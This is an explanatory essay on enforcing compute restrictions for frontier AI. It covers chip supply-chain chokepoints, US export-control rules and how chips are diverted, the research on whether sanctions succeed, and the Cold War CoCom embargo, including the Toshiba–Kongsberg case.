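# Sanctions Evasion and the Enforcement of Compute Restrictions on Frontier AI

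## What are compute restrictions, and what would they have to achieve?

Compute restrictions are rules that limit who may obtain the chips used to train and run advanced AI, or how much computing anyone may do with them. The best-known examples are the US export controls that have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The most ambitious are proposals for a worldwide cap on AI computing, which are still at the stage of concepts and early talks.

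"Compute" means processing power, measured by the number of chips or by the operations they perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options, identifies three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. And operations can be counted, which gives a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control, since anyone who holds a copy can make another.

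### Why frontier AI needs thousands of chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text, measures how far its predictions miss, adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. An AI chip is built with thousands of simple arithmetic units, compared with the few dozen versatile cores of an ordinary processor, and very fast memory next to the units keeps them supplied with data. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, and developers have to connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine.

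The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. One H100 would need about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold, and ten thousand would need about a month. Those ten thousand chips would draw roughly 10 megawatts, based on the conversion in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. The largest runs are now well past 10²⁵ FLOP, since frontier training compute has doubled about every six months.

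A thousand H100s would reach the same total in ten months, so a limit on cluster size would not stop a developer willing to run a small cluster for longer. A limit on total FLOP would close that gap, but enforcing it requires knowing how long each cluster ran and what it was doing.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it better for running models.

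### The supply chain

Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. These machines use light of very short wavelength to draw patterns on silicon. Each AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which three firms produce: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative supplier of comparable scale or yield for this step.

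After packaging, many more companies handle the chips. Assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors to data-centre operators. The operators use the servers themselves or rent them out over the internet, sometimes to customers on another continent.

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. AI chips have at least four: lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could, in the worst case, stop the production of new AI chips, because only a handful of plants would have to close. That seems right as a technical judgement, though it leaves politics and law aside. But most of the chokepoint companies answer to governments other than the American one, so Washington needs either those governments' cooperation or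 a legal claim that reaches the companies. Control of a chokepoint also affects only chips that haven't been made yet. About 20 million frontier AI chips already exist, and nobody knows where all of them are once they move further down the supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to, as McGuire recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

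### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries, buyers or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Most of them cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are a clear example, because the same server can run a shopping assistant or analyse drone footage.

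Restricting compute starts with a control list. On the American list, entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The entries define chips by performance instead of by name, mainly through a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. Officials have to set a threshold score, and chip designers can then aim just below it.

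A listed chip can still be sold if the exporter obtains a licence. The application names the product, the quantity and the end user, who will finally operate the goods. BIS then decides under a published policy. "Presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approvals are a poor guide to deliveries, since a Commerce official testified in July that "very few" chips had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending the H200 to China.

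According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS guidance applies the licence requirement to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence, as its parent would. The requirement also continues to apply after the first sale. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys a server subject to American export controls and later sends it to China, that is a re-export and needs its own licence.

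The United States claims jurisdiction over chips made in a Taiwanese factory under the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies US export law to a good made entirely abroad if the good is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on American equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to further foreign-made goods, as the law firm Covington explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Other governments may dislike this claim, but a company that ignores it risks losing American tools and software it cannot easily replace.

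As of December 2026, these rules keep China from buying the strongest American chips but allow some sales of less powerful ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, or memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more, face a presumption of denial. These include Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips under both limits, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, get case-by-case review if they go directly from the United States to a user in China. The exporter must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, that an independent American laboratory will test the chips, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what the exporter has sold in the United States. Re-exports of the same chips to China,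 and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and a bill before Congress would ban sales of ASML's older immersion machines too. Chinese companies could long avoid these controls by renting chips. Since 19 November 2026, however, exporters have needed a licence for chips that they know will serve a data centre renting Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s' worth, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

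All of this paperwork happens at or before the sale. The controls rely on someone being able to check afterwards who is using the chips and whether they have moved, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Diversion, the transfer of a lawfully sold good to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed, exploits that gap. The case now before Congress concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire writes that suppliers sent it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper, and investigators want to know whether it was a front for Chinese buyers and how many chips went on to China.

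Transshipment means shipping goods through a third country, in this case to hide their destination. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this can leave a trace in customs data. When a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it tracks where goods are going, while China records an import from Taiwan because it tracks where they were made. This creates a mismatch between the two countries' figures. Lawful trade through third countries produces the same mismatch, so it is a reason to look closer but not proof of smuggling.

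### Slowing, denying and halting

Governments restrict trade for two broad purposes, coercion and denial. Coercion means using sanctions to make a government change its policy. Denial means using controls to keep a good or capability out of a target's hands, whatever its policy. The American chip controls are a form of denial, because they include no demand that Beijing could meet in return for the chips. A worldwide limit on AI would also rely on denial, though its members might need coercion as well to bring in a government that refused to join.

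How completely the restrictions must deny access to compute depends on their purpose. Officials have given more than one, and three recur in the debate.

**Slowing a rival.** One purpose of compute restrictions is to stay ahead of a rival. BIS justified its January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Restrictions succeed in this sense if the rival gets a given capability later, or has less compute to use it with, than it would have had without them. The size of the effect is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Small leaks matter little, since each smuggled chip narrows the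 gap by about one chip's worth, and a control that stops most of the flow achieves most of its purpose. The January rule follows this logic when it lets exporters sell China up to half the volume they sell in America. Such a quota makes sense if the aim is to preserve a lead, but very little sense if it is to keep a capability out of China entirely.

**Denying one actor a given capability.** The original controls had a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed them to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, as it restated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The November 2026 rule, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), names a different capability, the training of advanced models by companies from "countries of concern". A policy of this kind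 succeeds only if the actor lacks the capability, however large a lead others have. The effect of a small leak depends on how much compute the capability takes. Smuggling in 2,000 chips does not defeat the policy if the capability needs 100,000, but it does if the capability needs 500. Many military and police uses are closer to the second case, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The requirement also tends to fall as developers find more efficient methods, so a control that denies a capability this year may not deny it in three years.

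**Halting dangerous development everywhere.** A halt is a worldwide stop to AI development above a set level. It succeeds if nobody exceeds that level, including rival states, private companies and the enforcing governments' own laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten's principle is that any place with enough capacity to break the agreement must be under control, and they divide the work into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, governments must steer every new chip into a monitored data centre, and someone must find the chips that were already outside these centres when the agreement began. Export controls help with the second task but do almost nothing for the other two.

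A leak too small to matter in a race between two countries can therefore defeat a halt, if it supplies enough compute for one forbidden training run. The danger depends on how much compute a single actor can bring together. A million stray chips held by thousands of unconnected owners might do no harm, but far fewer could if they were in one hidden data center. Distance between chips is also less of an obstacle than it used to be, since developers are learning to train a model across several sites at once. Controls that slow a rival for two years and then collapse have still produced a two-year lead, whereas a halt that collapses after two years has only delayed the development it was meant to prevent, though that delay may well be worth having.

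## How often do sanctions succeed, and does the success rate apply to chips?

The best-known estimate is that sanctions succeed about a third of the time. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) bases it on 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. Some cases had several targets, goals or phases, so the book makes 204 separate judgements and counts 70 of them (34%) as successes. The 1990 second edition also reported 34%, with 40 successes among 115 cases. Much of the later research uses or disputes the book's data.

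### Forty successes or five

Hufbauer and colleagues rate each case from 1 to 4 on two measures. The first is the outcome, where 1 means the government imposing the sanctions (the sender) failed, 3 means it got part of what it wanted, and 4 means it got most or all of it. The second is the sanctions' contribution to the outcome, which can be negative (1), little or none (2), substantial (3), or decisive (4). They multiply the two ratings and count a score of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. The sanctions on South Africa score 12, because apartheid ended (4) and Hufbauer and colleagues think sanctions contributed substantially (3).

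This is a fairly low bar. The study's scale defines a contribution mark of 3 as "substantial", but its conclusions describe a 9 as a "modest contribution" to a goal that the sender partly realised. The marks also depend on judgement, mostly that of scholars who had already studied the individual cases, as the study acknowledges. Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54% of cases, so in roughly one case in five they got it mainly for reasons other than the sanctions.

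The rate varies a good deal with the sender's goal:

| Goal | Successes | Judgements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |

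In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes in the second edition and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

Pape found that force or the threat of force had determined the outcome in 18 of the 40 cases. For example, the Indian army conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, so sanctions explain little of the outcome. In 1925 the League of Nations rejected sanctions against Greece and staged a naval demonstration instead. Pape found no meaningful concession in another eight cases. Another six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property, and he could not decide three others.

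The five remaining successes were modest. The Soviet Union released six Britons accused of spying, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to free three prisoners convicted of murdering Americans. Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China, and South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Pape also removed 30 of the 115 cases from the total because they were duplicates, trade disputes or wartime measures. That left five successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

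Hufbauer and colleagues kept their looser standard in the 2007 edition. They argue that governments usually combine sanctions with diplomacy and often with force, and that sanctions can contribute to a result without determining it. They still count the sanctions in both world wars as at least partly successful, and call the claim that sanctions never work "demonstrably wrong".

The two sides are largely answering different questions, since Pape asks whether sanctions can replace force and Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions help. On his own question, Pape has the stronger argument in cases where one side conquered the other, such as Hyderabad, which should never have been on the list. But his rule is harsh in mixed cases. If a target conceded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he credits only the threat, even if years of sanctions had weakened the target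 first. Still, for sanctions used alone on an issue the target cares about, the true success rate is probably much closer to Pape's figure than to a third.

### Threats that never become sanctions

The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) breaks down their outcomes by goal. The most common goal is defending human rights, with 455 cases. About 40% of these ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure, and the rest are still in force. About two-thirds of those that have ended therefore succeeded at least partly. Sanctions meant to destabilise a government did much worse.

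Those figures look high compared with Pape's, partly because they come from public documents and the sanctioning governments' own announcements. A government that lifts a sanction after many years has an interest in saying that it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such claims, because the government's aims may have changed in the meantime.

Success rates based only on imposed sanctions may also be too low, because they leave out the threats that worked. If a country knows it would give in once sanctions began to hurt, it does better to give in when they are first threatened and avoid the damage. The countries that end up under sanctions are therefore disproportionately those least willing to concede. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, of which 40 would rather concede than live under sanctions. If 30 of the 40 concede at the threat, the government imposes sanctions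 on the other 70, and ten of those concede later. Because of this selection effect, a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 14%, although the policy worked 40% of the time.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers 1971 to 2000 and includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, analysed 842 of its cases. In 664 of them the sender made a threat first, and half of those threats never led to sanctions, because the target gave way, the two sides settled or the sender let the matter drop. With threats included, targets changed their policies in more than half of all cases, according to Felbermayr and colleagues. That figure is not directly comparable with Pape's. Bapat and colleagues, for instance, count any negotiated settlement as a success, which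 is an easier test than his.

The selection effect may also explain why governments impose sanctions that they expect to fail. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that a government has to carry out some of its threats for later ones to be believed. A sanction that doesn't change its target's behavior could still be worthwhile if it deters other governments, though nobody can observe that deterrence directly.

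### What makes success more likely

Researchers have proposed many explanations for why some sanctions work, and their results conflict. Bapat and colleagues suspected that the conflict came partly from the choice of statistical model, since a factor can look important in one regression but not in another that includes different variables. They tested every combination of 18 factors from the literature, 262,143 models in all. Only two factors, a severe cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution, raised the chance of success in nearly every model, both for threats and for imposed sanctions.

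Some other studies support the finding on cost, but not all do. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, against 1.6% for failures, and cost stayed significant in all their regressions. Pape found no significant relationship after recoding the cases, and he pointed to Iraq, which had lost 48% of its income to sanctions without giving way. Both results can be true if success depends on the cost relative to the value of what is at stake. A government will accept much greater losses to stay in power than to keep six foreigners in prison.

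The effect of institutions is less certain. Hufbauer and colleagues found that neither institutions nor the number of cooperating countries had a significant effect after allowing for other factors. Cooperation was higher in the successes than in the failures for major demands, but made little difference for small ones. The researchers also warn that sanctions can lose their force if the sender spends too long recruiting partners and weakens the measures too much to keep them.

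Sanctions with modest goals succeed more often in the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, as the table shows. The effect holds in their regressions on how much sanctions contributed to the outcome, but not in those on the outcome alone. In the TIES data, less important issues are also associated with success overall, but the effect is significant in only about half the models. The relationship is reversed for threats alone, which worked more often on important issues, such as territory or weapons proliferation. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the rule that small demands succeed.

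Sanctions also seem to succeed more often when the two countries were on good terms beforehand. Hufbauer and colleagues counted success in 46% of cases between friendly countries, 33% between neutral ones and 19% between antagonists. A friendly country has more trade and aid to lose, and it worries less that one concession will invite further demands. However, Bapat and colleagues found no consistent effect for formal alliances, a narrower measure than warm relations.

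The most recent attempt to settle some of these disagreements is Demena and van Bergeijk's *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025), which pools 334 estimates from 37 studies. They conclude that sanctions succeed more often when the two countries traded heavily beforehand, when their relations were good and when the sanctions were short. They also found modest to substantial publication bias, meaning that striking results were more likely to be published than dull ones, but the three effects remained after they corrected for it. Estimates based on the TIES data were consistently smaller than those based on the data of Hufbauer and colleagues. All 37 studies appeared by 2018, so the results don't reflect the measures against Russia after 2022.

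In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, successful sanctions episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures lasted 8.4. The successes were shorter partly because senders usually lift sanctions once they have worked, while failing ones can drag on since nobody wants to admit defeat.

Together, these factors explain at most about a quarter of the variation in whether sanctions succeed, according to regressions by Hufbauer and colleagues, who attribute some of the rest to personalities and luck.

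### Countries that help the target

The country imposing sanctions rarely controls everything the target might want to buy, and a third country may come to the target's aid. Researchers call such a country a black knight. In the Cold War it was usually the rival superpower, as when the Soviet Union supported Cuba. Hufbauer and colleagues found that episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. Among episodes that sought major policy changes, targets received such help in 35% of the failures and 10% of the successes, but the effect was not statistically significant in the regressions.

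Felbermayr and colleagues cite Bryan Early's finding that black knights, the countries that undermine sanctions, are among the factors that decide whether sanctions succeed. Early's remedy, which they also cite, is for the country imposing sanctions to extend its rules to companies in third countries. He considers this one of the main determinants of success. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, paid the United States a fine of $8.9 billion for handling payments for countries under American sanctions. One study that Felbermayr and colleagues review estimated that American pressure on other countries damaged the Cuban economy more than the loss of trade with America did.

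Most of the help that targets receive, however, is commercial. When a sender stops trading with a target, companies elsewhere can buy the target's goods cheaply or sell to it at a premium. China and India bought close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021, and they got the oil at a discount. Even small trading partners can have a large combined effect. Hufbauer and colleagues do not count covert trade as assistance, because they regard it as part of every episode.

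### Why there is no success rate for chips

Nearly all of these rates measure coercion, but the American chip controls are a form of denial, which the datasets handle badly or leave out. TIES includes only measures meant to persuade a country to change its policies. Pape excludes what he calls a strategic embargo, in which one state withholds critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in another's military capability. He reasons that such an embargo is unconditional and therefore cannot coerce anyone. The chip controls come close to fitting his definition of a strategic embargo, so his 6% does not apply to them.

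The closest figure to a success rate for denial is the 31% that Hufbauer and colleagues report for measures to weaken a country's military potential, but it is a poor guide. The group mixes both world wars and the Cold War technology embargo with attempts to stop countries building nuclear weapons, and senders backed up 78% of the successes with covert or military action. The scoring is also a problem, because delay does not count as a success when the aim was to stop a programme. They report that sanctions did not deter India, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran from their nuclear efforts, but have no doubt that the denial of key components added years to all four programmes.

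Pape judges that the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War failed as coercion but succeeded as denial. The Allies wanted to inflict enough hardship to make the German people press for surrender, and they also wanted to weaken the German war effort. The blockade produced no popular pressure on the government, which gave up only when it saw that its military position was hopeless, but it did contribute to the military defeat. Hufbauer and colleagues count the case as a success for sanctions, while Pape lists it among the cases decided by force. Neither classification measures how much the blockade weakened Germany. Pape suggests measuring that by the change in military production.

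The equivalent measure for chips is how much compute China has, compared with what it would have had without the controls. Success rates of one in three or one in twenty for past sanctions can't be used to estimate that difference, or the chance that chip controls will work, because they describe a different kind of policy. The correction for successful threats doesn't apply either, because China cannot avoid the controls by making concessions.

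Several of the predictors also don't apply to denial. Denial can work without hurting the target's economy as a whole, because a country could lose a tiny fraction of its income and still lack the chips for a large training run. Friendly relations make a government more willing to concede, but denial doesn't require a concession. Long duration counts against a coercive sanction, but the sender of a denial policy wants the controls to last, since they keep chips from the target for as long as they hold.

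The findings on third countries carry over, and they matter more for chips than they did for coercion. When sanctions are meant to coerce, a black knight who lends money to the target only reduces the economic harm. A third country that passes on chips supplies exactly what the controls are meant to withhold. Hufbauer and colleagues think that proponents of sanctions worry too much about leaks, because the moral weight of many countries acting together often counts for more than stopping all the trade. That may be good advice for coercion, but international disapproval doesn't make a smuggled chip any less useful.

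The economics of smuggling also apply to chips. An export ban makes a good scarce in the target country, which raises its price and makes smuggling worth the risk. Hufbauer and colleagues contrast this with financial sanctions, where the market tends to help the sender because lenders wait years for their money and already avoid risky borrowers. Purely financial sanctions succeeded in 36% of their cases, compared with 25% for trade controls alone. These rates are for sanctions meant to coerce the target, but the incentive to smuggle is the same whatever the sender's purpose, and it should be strongest for a small, expensive product with few substitutes.

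Targets also adapt by producing more at home. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions led Iran to raise production in some agricultural sectors by up to 30%. Farming is among the easier sectors to expand, and a country can't replace a leading chip factory in a few seasons. But chip controls also push targets to produce more at home, and this pressure grows with each year that the controls give domestic producers a protected market and a reason to invest.

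The success rates for coercion apply directly to one part of any compute restriction, which is getting other governments to take part. Most of the chokepoint companies are in countries friendly to Washington, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These countries trade heavily with the United States, and the demand that they stop selling certain goods to certain buyers is limited, though costly. On the evidence above, pressure has a reasonable chance of working there. There are precedents from the 1970s, when Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear reprocessing. Hufbauer and colleagues count both as successes, but Pape accepts only South Korea, arguing that Taiwan promised to stop and then carried on.

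A worldwide halt would be much harder to achieve, because a government that refused to join would quite likely be a rival and would probably see the demand as a threat to its security. Hufbauer and colleagues found only nine successful sanctions between antagonists, and seven of those also involved military force or the threat of it. A threat of sanctions made through an international institution might work better, given what Bapat and colleagues found, but their result averages over demands of every size, and few governments have ever received a demand this large.

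## Did the Cold War embargo keep the Soviet Union behind in computing?

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the technology embargo that the United States and its allies maintained against communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The embargo covered both computers and the machines for making them. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing throughout. It is harder to say how much of that lag the embargo caused, because Soviet agents and traders got a great deal of the restricted technology past it, and because the Soviet economy was bad at making computers for reasons unrelated to the embargo.

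### A gentleman's agreement

The allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they created in November 1949. Its members came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty and no enforcement powers. There was probably never even a written understanding, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Decisions had to be unanimous, and members carried them out through their own export laws. German officials told the researchers that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

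The committee kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Computers were on the industrial list, which had three grades. Members could sell the most sensitive items only with CoCom's permission, others only in limited quantities, and the rest as long as they monitored and reported the sales. The number of embargoed items peaked at 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 in 1958 and was 149 in 1976.

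At first, American aid kept Western Europe in the embargo. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. Under US law, countries that sold embargoed goods risked losing aid, but the United States never cut off aid for this reason. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

Any CoCom member could ask for an exception to sell an embargoed item, and any other member could block it. In 1977, CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet American companies were also the main users of the procedure, accounting for over a third of that year's requests, because they led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63% of the total. After the Soviet invasion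 of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions, according to the National Academies, the US government's scientific advisers.

### How Moscow got the rest

The fullest American account of Soviet evasion is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which the CIA prepared. In one of the two programmes it describes, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, collected documents and single pieces of hardware for Soviet designers to study. The commission passed the designers' requests to the KGB, military intelligence, East European spy services, trade officials and visiting academics. Between 1976 and 1980 these collectors brought back over 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents. About 90% of the documents were unclassified, and some came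 from public databases and scientific conferences.

The other programme bought production equipment in bulk, mostly through private trading firms that lied about where it was going. American officials identified more than 300 such firms in over 30 countries. In one year in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating silicon and ten devices for aligning circuit patterns on it. By the early 1980s it had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it bought legally.

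Neutral countries were useful for evading the embargo because they had never joined CoCom. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider cites an estimate of a hundred front companies in Austria alone, some of which declared Yugoslavia as the destination for components they sent to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. Austria tightened its controls under American pressure, but loopholes remained.

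The best-known trader was a West German, Richard Mueller, who at one time had more than 75 firms and met his Soviet customers in Moscow. Washington blacklisted him in 1981, but Time reported that he still bought two VAX minicomputers from the manufacturer's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAXes, which engineers could use to design chips. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Police and customs officers watched four crates for days in the Swedish port of Helsingborg, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), and Sweden and West Germany eventually seized much of the shipment. By then Mueller had already delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

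### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers and the computers that controlled the machines. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, it began in the autumn of 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary that agreed to sell four milling machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. The Soviet buyers insisted that the computer controls come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, which signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

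The machines could move along nine axes at once, which let them cut the complicated curves of a propeller blade. CoCom allowed no more than two, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg described its controllers in the same way. Neither country's customs service had the means to inspect the goods, so officials relied on the paperwork. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees restored the machines' full capability at the Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine then sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines, labelled as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million.

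Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and many European engineers saw CoCom as a way of protecting American industry. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974, though most were less advanced than those in this deal.

The deception held until December 1985, when Wako Koeki's former Moscow representative reported it to CoCom. He had lost his job and had reportedly tried to make Toshiba pay for his silence. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also gives a rival account, in which the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked backwards to find the cause. Washington had evidence but struggled to get its allies to act. A CIA analyst recalls in *The Toshiba Case* (1990) that Japan rejected American approaches twice in 1986 and admitted the violation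 only in mid-1987, after press reports had stirred up Congress.

American politicians had weak evidence for their claim that the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its former level. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy, which ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, were also poorly founded. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s, and much of their noise came from machinery inside the hull. Two of the big milling machines were in place by December 1983, but new classes of quiet submarine entered service in 1984 and 1985, so the submarines' designers must have started work long before. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, said that the Soviet advances in quieting were "by and large not stolen or bought" from the United States, though he excepted acoustics and production technology.

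The evidence better supports the view that the machines increased output. According to Wicken, Norwegian and American experts believed that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, as American yards still largely did, but only slowly. The new machines would have let the Soviet Union fit quiet propellers to its roughly 300 submarines much sooner.

The criminal penalties were light. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended prison terms of ten months and a year. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the big machines had run out, so the convictions covered only spare parts and software sent in 1984. The judges added that nobody had proved any harm to international peace and security. The administrative penalties were heavier. Japan barred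 Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and the parent company's top two executives resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Congress imposed sanctions on the firms in August 1988.

### How far behind, and why

In the 1960s Soviet engineers designed their own computers, and some were good. The BESM-6, completed in 1967, ran at about a million operations a second, perhaps a third of the speed of the fastest American machine. But Soviet factories made several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and software was scarce. At the end of the decade the government decided to build a single family, known as Ryad, based on the design of IBM's System/360. A machine that used the same instructions as an IBM could run the many programs IBM's customers had already written.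 Engineers could also work from smuggled machines and manuals, which saved years of design. In the mid-1970s the KGB had orders to obtain documents on IBM's next series, the System/370, and information on any later projects.

IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and the Soviet bloc's first Ryad computers appeared about seven years later, around 1972. The delay was about as long for the second Ryad series, which followed IBM's System/370. In personal computers, the Apple II came out in 1977, and the Agat, a Soviet machine modelled on it, went into production in 1984. In microelectronics, the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six in 1985, and credited most of the Soviet gain to illegally acquired equipment. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, so it had a reason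 to stress the damage from leaks. Launch dates probably understate the lag, because they don't reflect how many machines the factories made or how well they worked.

The decision to copy IBM's mainframes also caused part of the lag. Soviet engineers couldn't copy a model until it existed, so the Soviet Union would have trailed IBM by some years even if it could have bought every model openly.

The case for blaming the planned economy is strong. The Pentagon report itself attributes Soviet dependence on Western technology to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation, and predicts that even major reforms would change little. The Soviet Union also matched or led the West in several military fields, including explosives and some sensors, despite the same embargo. Unlike those fields, computing needed a wide range of reliable suppliers, which central planners were bad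 at creating.

Events after the allies abolished CoCom in 1994 support the same conclusion. According to russiandefpolicy's *Cold War Sans CoCom*, a Russian plant announced in 2019 that it would make a Japanese five-axis milling machine under licence, and said Russia had never produced that type before. Russia had not closed that gap in the 25 years since the embargo ended. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Russian industry was in collapse for much of that period.

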